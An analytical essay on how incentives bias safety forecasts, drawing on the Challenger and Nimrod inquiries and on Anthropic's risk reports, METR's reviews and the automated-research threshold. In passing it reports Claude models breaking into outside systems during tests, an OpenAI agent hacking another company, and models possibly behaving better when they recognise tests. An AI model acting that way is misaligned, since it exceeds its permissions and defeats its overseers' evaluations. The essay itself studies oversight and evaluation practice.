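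Asking other experts in the field might not have helped much. Benjamin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which neurologists working on a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, 138 experts were too optimistic about experiments other people had run. Specialists may share the optimism common in their field even when they have no stake in a project, so past success rates may correct a forecast better than a second specialist would.

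### Challenger and Nimrod

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its seven crew members in January 1986. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

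NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before retiring the fleet in 2011. If the chance of a loss had been 1 in 100 per flight, the probability of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. Feynman questioned the engineers after the Challenger accident, so they had the benefit of hindsight, but the managers had it too.

Feynman also found a goal that officials had stated as a forecast. They argued that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

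The accident began with the rubber seals in a booster rocket's joints. Hot gas had damaged these seals on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any damage. In one case the gas had burned a third of the way through a seal, and officials called this a safety factor of three, as though the remaining two-thirds were a planned margin. They then treated each flight that survived with damaged seals as a reason to accept the damage on the next.

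The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. According to the commission, a senior manager asked the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then withdrew its objection.

The second example involves a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, but it missed the danger.

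Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case had become paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems presented the job as complete when it had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The ministry's independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, supported the work without having read BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to encourage the people writing them to look for dangers.

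Both inquiries show how people can come to treat a lack of accidents as proof of safety. An AI developer whose safeguards have not yet visibly failed could make the same mistake. Because both inquiries began after a disaster, they can't show how often managers' confidence is justified.

### Four safeguards at once

Small errors matter more when a release depends on several safeguards. Suppose that the developer in the filter example needs four of them by 1 March: the filter, a system for spotting misuse, better protection for the model's files and a process for banning abusive users. If each has a 90% chance of being ready, and the chances are independent, the probability that all four will be ready is

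0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 66%.

If the true chance for each safeguard is 75%, the chance of meeting the release date is only 32%. A reviewer might easily accept a 15-point overestimate for each safeguard, but together these errors overstate the chance of meeting the release date by 34 points.

Treating the four projects as independent is a strong assumption, because they probably share engineers, testers and managers. The table shows how much the answer depends on this assumption.

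| Chance for each safeguard | All four ready, if independent | If they succeed or fail together | If no two ever fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 90% | 60% |
| 75% | 32% | 75% | 0% |

The true probability usually lies between the values in the second and third columns. Suppose there is a 15% chance of a staff shortage that would delay all four safeguards, and each safeguard still has a 75% chance overall of being ready on time. If there is no shortage, each one's chance is 0.75 / 0.85, or about 88%. The probability that all four will be ready is then 0.85 × 0.88⁴, or about 52%.

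When a release needs every safeguard, shared causes of delay make success on time more likely than it would seem if the delays were assumed to be independent. But if the safeguards back one another up, shared weaknesses make them less likely to succeed than the same assumption would suggest. Suppose an attacker has to defeat four layers of protection, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four layers fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If 2% of attempts exploit a weakness that all the layers share, and each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, all four fail together in about 2% of attempts, which is 200 times as often.

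A developer that multiplies the failure rates of its safeguards can become far too confident, because a single problem could defeat several of them at once. Before multiplying them, it should ask what could cause such a joint failure and record its probability as a separate estimate.

### Anthropic's revised ratings

Readers can rarely compare a developer's estimate of its safeguards with a later correction. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report allowed such a comparison, and Anthropic corrected another of its findings in a later post.

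| Subject | Earlier assessment | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from chemical and biological weapons in February 2026 | Very low | Low, corrected in August |
| Risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low, in February | Low, in August |
| Known incidents of Claude models breaking into real outside systems during tests | Three, in July | Four, in September |

The first change followed the discovery of a gap in Anthropic's weapons filters. The company introduced the filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These exchanges also did not go through the company's usual review.

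Anthropic later had a Claude model search all the messages people had sent on these platforms. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of them from Anthropic's own teams or from exercises in which testers deliberately attacked the model. Staff read those 62, plus 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

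The February estimate might therefore have been right about the harm, but it rested on a wrong belief about the safeguards. Testing how many harmful requests the filter blocked could not have revealed the mistake, because such tests measure a filter only where it is running. Forecasting whether a safeguard will work also requires a separate estimate of how much of the traffic it covers. If a filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests it checks but covers only 90% of the traffic, it stops about 86% of all harmful requests (0.95 × 0.90) when they are spread evenly across users, and fewer if attackers find the part it doesn't cover.

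In February, Anthropic had not considered these platforms a possible source of risk. It now writes that the discovery implies "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is a sensible conclusion, and a forecaster can apply it by widening her range after a surprise, even a harmless one.

The second change concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer would reject. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) had called the risk of catastrophe from such behaviour "very low, but not fully negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company raised its rating to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had chosen the higher rating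 because it was less certain.

A Claude model that reviewed the draft with access to internal discussions wrote that the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company". Some senior staff may have believed the risk was several times higher than others did, or they may have disagreed only about which word to use. If each of them had given a numerical estimate, it would have been clear which was true, and readers would have learned more from the published range than from the word "low".

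Anthropic's count of incidents changed because its first search had missed some records. In July, the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, the office of US Representative Casar asked in a letter whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were no others, and it could not. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found more transcripts while gathering material for METR, and that these contained a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious.

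The fourth case dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of that model in March, before anyone knew of the case. It agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. The January case happened in a test without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use. But a lack of known incidents is weaker evidence of safety when the search for them is incomplete, as it was here.

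### How well the arguments support the rating

The misalignment section of the August report is structured like a safety case, with eight numbered claims. In the third, Anthropic claims it is "very unlikely" that severe misalignment exists across a wide range of situations without its knowledge. It gives four lines of evidence, and says two make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion is stronger than any single line of evidence supports, which is legitimate if the lines are independent.

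To see why, suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, each for someone who began at 50% and saw only that line of evidence. In odds, these are 0.25 and 0.54. Independent evidence multiplies the odds:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 = 0.018, or a probability of about 2%.

However, if all four lines of evidence drew on the same underlying facts, the probability would stay near 20%. Some overlap seems likely. Two of the lines, experience with earlier models and the assessment of current ones, could be wrong for the same reason if models can recognise tests and behave better during them. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its report, but without numbers a reader can't work out how much it weakens the conclusion.

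Mowshowitz describes another case of dependence in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from unknown, widespread misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Mowshowitz objects that if such misalignment existed, the company's checks would already have failed to detect it, so the company probably wouldn't have mitigated it either. An estimate of whether a safeguard will work should therefore assume the situation in which it is needed, where other things have already gone wrong.

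Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its sources, so he doubts the arguments could support an overall rating of "very low". Anthropic could reply that it rated engineered misalignment separately. Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium", but he concedes that nobody has strictly defined the difference between these ratings. He became less confident that the risk was low as he read, because he had expected stronger arguments.

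METR's October review was milder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Such reviewers can check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence they are given, but they can't easily discover what the developer left out. A similar review in February would probably not have revealed that the filters were off for contractors, because Anthropic didn't know to mention it.

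### A percentage from OpenAI

OpenAI made a more precise claim in April 2025, in the safety document for its o3 and o4-mini models. Testers had spent about 1,000 hours producing 309 unsafe conversations about biological threats. OpenAI then found that its new monitor would have blocked all but four of them, or 98.7%.

Unlike "likely to be mitigated", this figure can be compared with a forecast or with a later model's result. Readers can also calculate its uncertainty. With four misses in 309 conversations, the true miss rate for similar conversations could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3.3%. But the test used a fixed set of conversations, and OpenAI warned that it did not simulate attackers who change their approach after the monitor blocks them. A forecast of how the monitor would do against real attackers would therefore have to predict worse performance than this test result,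 with less certainty.

Anthropic's August report gives a vaguer rating but more information about how safeguards failed in practice. The Next Web writes that no rival has published anything comparable. In the same month, X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed development after one of its agents hacked another company, and had delayed a model's release, citing a safety review. OpenAI had evidently become less confident about something, but outsiders can't tell which estimate it revised or by how much. The ideal report would combine OpenAI's percentages with Anthropic's record of failures.

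### Testing the filter

A developer can reduce the builders' influence by separating four tasks: defining failure, attacking the safeguard, forecasting the result and judging it.

The developer should define failure before the test. For example, it might decide that the filter fails if it lets through too many harmful requests, allows even one complete answer on a short list of the most dangerous topics, or does not run for some group of users. The developer should also decide who may waive the rule, and exclude anyone who wants the launch. After hot gas damaged a seal on a flight in 1985, NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches, but the manager of the booster project waived it for each later flight, including Challenger's last.

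The pass mark for a safeguard test should be higher than the success rate the developer needs. Suppose a filter must block at least 95% of harmful requests, and the developer tests it on 300. If the pass mark is also 95%, a filter slightly worse than required would pass almost half the time. If the developer allows at most eight misses, which means blocking 97.3%, a filter whose true rate is 95% would pass only about 3% of the time. This assumes the requests are independent, and 300 variations on one idea are much weaker evidence than 300 different ideas.

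The rule should also limit the number of attempts. A poor filter with a 30% chance of passing any one test has a 66% chance of passing at least one of three. After a failure, the engineers should have to change the filter and test it on new requests.

A separate group should then argue that the filter will fail. Feynman praised the way NASA checked the shuttle's software. An independent group took an "adversary attitude" towards the programmers, tested their work as a customer would, and studied every error found at this stage to learn how it had arisen. The group ran the programs, whereas QinetiQ approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports. For the filter, the group would write the strongest case against release, including users the filter might not cover and weaknesses it might share with other safeguards. Its members should not also judge the result.

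Before the test, the builders and the critics each give a probability that the filter will pass. They should also estimate how likely a bad filter would be to pass, because a pass is stronger evidence that the filter is good if bad filters rarely pass. For example, if there is a 70% chance that the filter is good, and a good filter passes 95% of the time, they still need the pass rate for bad filters to calculate how likely the filter is to be good once it passes.

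| Chance that a bad filter passes | Chance that the filter is good, after a pass |
|---|---|
| 60% | 79% |
| 10% | 96% |

In the first row, the calculation is (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60). Passing an easy test barely changes the estimate, though people may treat it as good news. If the critics expect a bad filter to pass, the developer should improve the test before running it.

Finally, the people who judge the answers should not know the release date or whether a borderline case would delay it. In a small company they may know the date anyway, but the developer can still withhold which version of the filter produced the answers and record their verdict before anyone discusses the schedule. Morton Thiokol's managers, by contrast, made their decision in a conference call with the customer, who wanted to launch the next day.

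This procedure takes time and staff, so a developer might reserve it for safeguards whose failure would be hard to undo. It also can't account for attacks nobody has thought of. The developer should therefore set the forecast for the filter's first six months in use below the forecast for the test, and record both.

### What only the builders know

One objection is that this procedure takes judgment away from the people who know most. The Challenger disaster supports this, since the engineers who worked on the shuttle were far more realistic about its risks than the managers above them. The Nimrod Review does too. In it, Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be "home-grown" because outside contractors had produced a document that the aircraft's users did not own or properly understand.

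The clinical investigators also knew their projects best, yet they were badly overoptimistic. One likely reason they did worse than NASA's engineers is that a lead investigator is both engineer and manager. She designs the trial, raises the money for it and depends on its success. NASA's engineers knew about the hardware but didn't have to defend the launch schedule. This suggests that people who know a project well forecast it better when they don't also have to win support for it.

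Builders also judge some questions better than others. The investigators could partly tell which treatments would work but had little idea which trials would finish on time. A developer might therefore rely more on the filter's engineers to judge which safeguard is weakest than to predict when any of them will be ready. To estimate those dates, it can start from how late earlier safeguards were.

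The coordinator can ask each engineer privately, "If this filter fails in its first six months, what will probably have caused it?" This draws on what the engineers know without asking them to vouch for their own work. She passes the answers to the critics, who can test for those causes, and to the forecaster, who sets the probability. The engineers should then see the forecast and be able to correct factual mistakes in writing. If they still think it is too low, the developer can record their own estimate next to the forecaster's and score both.

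## When a forecast decides whether a safety threshold is met

Some safety policies make a forecast the trigger for action. Suppose the developer in the filter example has promised to spend four months on extra safeguards as soon as it expects a model to be able to help someone make a biological weapon. If the executive in charge of the launch also decides what the company expects, a low forecast saves her four months. When the evidence is evenly balanced, she can reach a low forecast without lying, by reading each doubtful test result a little generously. Euro governments may have done the same when they kept predicting that their deficits would fall back within the 3% limit.

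If a developer wrongly forecasts that a model is just below a threshold, the mistake may never be discovered, because the tests that would expose it are often among the measures that only start once the threshold is met. An over-optimistic deadline, by contrast, is exposed when the date passes. A single cut-off also magnifies the effect of small errors. Lowering a forecast from 52% to 48% would hardly matter for most purposes, but if it moves the forecast below the cut-off, it could cancel four months of work.

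The fullest public record of such a threshold concerns AI-accelerated research at Anthropic. The company declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026, after nine months in which it changed the wording, surveyed its staff and disagreed with METR about how to describe the results.

### What counts as doubled progress

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the old policy required the company to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. The new policy allowed more flexible responses and described the threshold for automated research partly in terms of AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

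Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. Anthropic published a clearer definition on 2 April and said the change did not significantly affect the policy's substance. Its August risk report also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the recent changes.

Under the version in force since 8 July, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would meet the threshold. So would a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has three conditions:

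- Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

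Doubling the pace of AI progress is a demanding standard because gains compound. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double the pace must deliver two normal years of progress, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

The word "expect" is sensible because much of the evidence, according to Anthropic, "is derived from lagging indicators" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). By the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is over, so safeguards triggered by those scores will arrive late. But the policy doesn't specify how likely the doubling must be, or how soon it must come, before Anthropic "expects" it.

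### A survey of sixteen employees

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Claude Opus 4.6 was too good for most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

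METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several flaws in a survey of 16 employees, a sample METR considered too small. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. The survey's introduction described it to staff as one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and the table containing the crucial question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing might lead employees to understate what the model could do.

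Five of the 16 employees initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But rechecking only the alarming answers can only make the result more reassuring, because any misreadings among the other 11 employees would have gone unnoticed.

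One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different", and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, and expected the company to correct the report. One answer in sixteen makes little difference to the total, but the error favoured Anthropic.

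METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. The survey was therefore a poor way to reach the conclusion, even though the conclusion seems to have been correct.

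METR also pointed out that ruling out full automation is not enough. If AI systems ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the research direction, progress could still speed up enormously. By August, this kind of acceleration had become the main issue.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report covered models up to 15 July. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares Anthropic's public account with the private version that METR read. Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

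METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator, a measure meant to reveal acceleration before test scores do, implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was true, but it would also have been true if the factor were 1.3, so readers could not tell that the company was so close to its threshold.

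METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. So the two organisations mostly agreed about the facts, and METR's main complaint was that the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic had at least told the public that its models were a key factor in keeping progress fast, although it was fairly confident that other factors had caused the initial speed-up in 2025.

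### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

In its 26 October prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. It amended the prospectus on 2 November to add that this had happened before and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR published its own estimate three days later. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many test results into one score. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report the main figures.

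| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising |
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the third row is wider because it also covers choices such as what to assume about the difficulty of the tasks, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR suggested that the figure in the last row may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

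METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also warned that much of the evidence it had to withhold could be interpreted in several ways.

Even an exact figure for METR's comparison wouldn't show whether Anthropic had met its threshold. METR compared the current pace with that of one recent period, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress Anthropic has ever made without significant help from AI. Brinsa notes that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was. But if AI was already helping a little during that period, METR's baseline was too high and the true acceleration was greater.

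In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the safety document for its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the prospectus again to say it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

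The company moved from "may imminently meet" to "met" in eight days. It didn't disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but couldn't publish them, so the public can't check the reasoning now or score the forecast later.

### What Anthropic then had to do

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow its research. Under its policy, the company plans to:

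- carry out ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models;
- assess Claude's behaviour systematically, using interpretability and tests designed to fool its own auditing methods;
- find weaknesses in its safeguards better than its bug-bounty participants can, a goal it had already met in October;
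- report on all of this, with a review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

GovAI describes Anthropic's obligation at this threshold as pursuing the relevant items in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which are goals rather than commitments. The policy also recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry. For example, developers should be able to show that even their most privileged employees, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

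In the 10 November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. On 2 December, its policy page still listed the July version as current.

These duties are light enough that Anthropic had much less reason to forecast low than it would have had under a rule that could halt training. Milder consequences can make a developer's forecasts more honest, but the forecasts then protect people less. A developer's incentives also depend on where the forecast appears. Forecasting fast acceleration in a risk report means more work and more criticism, while in a prospectus it may attract investors, and a company that leaves an important risk out of a prospectus can face lawsuits. This might help explain why Anthropic was more forthcoming in November, but there is no direct evidence for this.

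### Why the estimates looked low

The survey's flaws and the wording of the August report all made the threshold look further away, and that part of the record is consistent with self-interest. But desirability bias changes what people believe, so it should have lowered the private estimate as well, and it can't explain why the public version was more reassuring than the private one. That difference came from how Anthropic chose to present its belief. It may have wanted to avoid trouble, protect secrets or simply answer the question in its policy.

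Other evidence counts against self-interest as the explanation. Anthropic gave METR the figures that METR then used to criticise the company, and in November Anthropic declared the threshold met without waiting for proof from current models. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

People without Anthropic's duties also made low forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks they should have seen the acceleration coming, but they had no threshold to avoid, so an estimate that turns out too low doesn't prove that the forecaster wanted a low number.

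Confidentiality explains some of the missing detail. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, defended the company's redactions to METR's report by saying the details were commercially sensitive. This is a reasonable argument for withholding training data or a research method, but a weaker one for the August wording, because a competitor would learn little more from "roughly two" than from "not yet by a factor of 2".

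Unclear definitions probably contributed as well. The survey's respondents had different thresholds in mind, and readers of the February policy could disagree about whether it referred to progress or productivity. Attributing progress to AI causes similar trouble. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.8 times the old rate. Under the July wording, the whole doubling counts as long as AI plausibly caused a substantial part of it, but someone who remembered only "AI doubles progress" might conclude that Anthropic had fallen short of the threshold.

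Finally, an honest forecaster could have said "less than two" in August and "we expect to reach two" in November, because the estimates were uncertain and new evidence kept arriving. Mowshowitz recounts that the estimated speed-up was 1.5 or more in a September safety document, about 1.7 in a later one, and about 1.9 from METR once it included recent unreleased models.

The public record isn't enough to tell how much each of these explanations contributed. That would take dated probabilities from individual employees and a record of what each person knew and stood to lose, and Anthropic has published nothing of this kind. If employees whose projects faced delays under the new duties had consistently given lower probabilities than colleagues with the same data, that would suggest their stake influenced their forecasts.

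### How much faster staff think they are

Surveys of staff are cheap and quick, and employees notice changes in their work long before these show up in test scores. But people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a trial by METR in early 2025, 16 software developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. On average, they overestimated its effect on their working time by 40 percentage points.

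Those results concern models that are nearly two years old. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that later models do speed developers up. The trials have also become harder to run reliably, so there is no equally good measurement to check current beliefs against. Such trials require developers to do part of the work without AI, which slows them down more as AI improves.

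In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the median answer was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard adds little value if the project didn't need one. Value is the more relevant measure for a threshold about research progress.

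METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or the trial may have made them too sceptical. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed a tenfold gain on at least two questions. It could inspect the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample was far from random.

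Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work have risen quickly. An earlier survey of heavy users found a median speed-up of 2 times and an average above 3, according to a thread quoted in *wunan's shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The thread's author suspected that the figures were inflated. By October 2026, employees voting in informal polls on the company's chat system said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Colleagues could presumably see one another's votes, which would make it harder to report a low number.

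A twelvefold speed-up at work may make models improve less than twelve times as fast. Kwa, a METR researcher who has tried to infer the speed-up from Anthropic's code output, notes that work other than coding can limit the overall gain. Suppose a researcher spends half of her time coding and AI makes that half 12 times faster. A day's work now takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 days, so she is about 1.8 times as fast overall. She may then have to wait for computing power to run her experiments.

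Cotra starts from the other direction and asks how much faster researchers must be working if capabilities improve twice as fast. Part of the improvement comes from computing power used in training, which AI doesn't speed up, so better algorithms would have to arrive perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up about 4 to 9 times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra arrives at a very uncertain estimate of about 10 times.

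This is close to the 12 that Anthropic's employees reported, so their answers could be consistent with METR's estimate. But the agreement depends heavily on the weight given to labour relative to computing power. If the two matter equally, 12 times the labour makes discovery √12, or about 3.5, times as fast. If labour counts for only 30%, discovery is 12^0.3, or about 2.1, times as fast. Staff estimates therefore can't establish whether progress has doubled, even if every employee reports her own speed-up accurately.

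Employees' motives can also bias these answers in either direction. An employee may overstate how much the tools help because she enjoys them or is proud of them, then understate it when told that a survey will help rule out that a safety threshold has been met. A company can't assume that the two biases cancel out.

METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, survey more people, and question managers or productivity researchers as well as the staff who do the work. It would also like to survey the same people repeatedly to compare their forecasts with their later reports. Its respondents estimated a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025 and a twofold gain for March 2026, and predicted a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027. A rising trend in neutral, repeated surveys would be a good reason to investigate further, even if nobody trusts the exact level.

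### A worked example of shading

Suppose a forecaster's central estimate is that AI capabilities are improving at 1.95 times the old rate. She is uncertain by a standard deviation of 0.21 on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply. This gives a 95% range of about 1.3 to 2.9, similar to the range that METR said would not surprise it. The distance from her estimate to the threshold of 2 is

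(ln 2 − ln 1.95) / 0.21 = 0.12 standard deviations.

Under a normal distribution, this means a 45% chance that the true pace is above 2. If she lowers her central estimate by 10%, to 1.755, it sits 0.62 standard deviations below 2 and the chance falls to 27%.

| | Honest forecast | Shaded by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.95 | 1.755 |
| Chance that the pace is above 2 | 45% | 27% |
| Rule: act if the central estimate is at least 2 | Not met | Not met |
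| Rule: act if the chance is at least 25% | Met | Met |

Under the first rule, the developer does nothing even when the forecast is honest and the odds are close to 50-50. The rule is also easy to manipulate when the estimate is close to the threshold. If the honest estimate were 2.1, lowering it by 5% would bring it below 2.

The 25% rule still applies when the estimate is shaded by 10%, but it would stop applying if the shading were slightly more than 11%. A rule with a 10% threshold would apply until the shading reached about 22%.

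The forecaster can also defeat a probability rule by claiming too much certainty. If she gives the shaded estimate of 1.755 and cuts the standard deviation from 0.21 to 0.10, the chance of exceeding 2 falls to about 10%. Reviewers should therefore check the range of her forecast as well as the central estimate.

### Choosing a better trigger

A developer can work out what probability should trigger safety measures by comparing their cost with the harm they would prevent. Suppose the measures cost $10 million whether or not they are needed, and would prevent $40 million of harm if the threshold has been met. The trigger should then be a 25% chance that the threshold has been met, because above that the expected harm prevented is more than $10 million. The harm from a possible catastrophe is much larger and harder to put in dollars, which is a reason to set the trigger lower.

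Low triggers produce false alarms. If forecasts are well calibrated, a developer that acts on a 25% forecast will find that the threshold had not been met in about three out of four cases. Executives may come to resent the rule or pressure the forecasters. Graduated duties would help. A 10% chance might require an outside review, a 25% chance better logging and monitoring, and a 50% chance the full set of measures. Anthropic's policy already says that it may be sensible to have earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding mitigations.

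A safety margin is simpler. The developer keeps the central estimate but acts when it reaches 1.7 instead of 2, which would trigger action for both forecasts in the table. This doesn't require a probability, so nobody can avoid the trigger by claiming to be more certain than they are. But a fixed margin doesn't account for how uncertain the estimate is. With a central estimate of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4, there is a 29% chance that the pace is above 2, so a 25% rule would require action even though the margin would not.

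Neither rule removes the forecaster's reason to forecast low, and it would help if someone outside the company decided whether a threshold is met. Anthropic has taken some steps in this direction. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures from inside. Their listed tasks also include verifying safety practices and reporting incidents, but not deciding whether Anthropic has met a threshold. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but, as Mowshowitz notes, had not done so.

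Outside evaluators won't always agree, either. METR's team was not unanimous about the acceleration, and Cotra drew a firmer conclusion about the threshold from the public version than most of the relevant researchers had drawn about July. It would be better to ask several evaluators for probabilities and apply a trigger to the median than to ask one for a yes or no.

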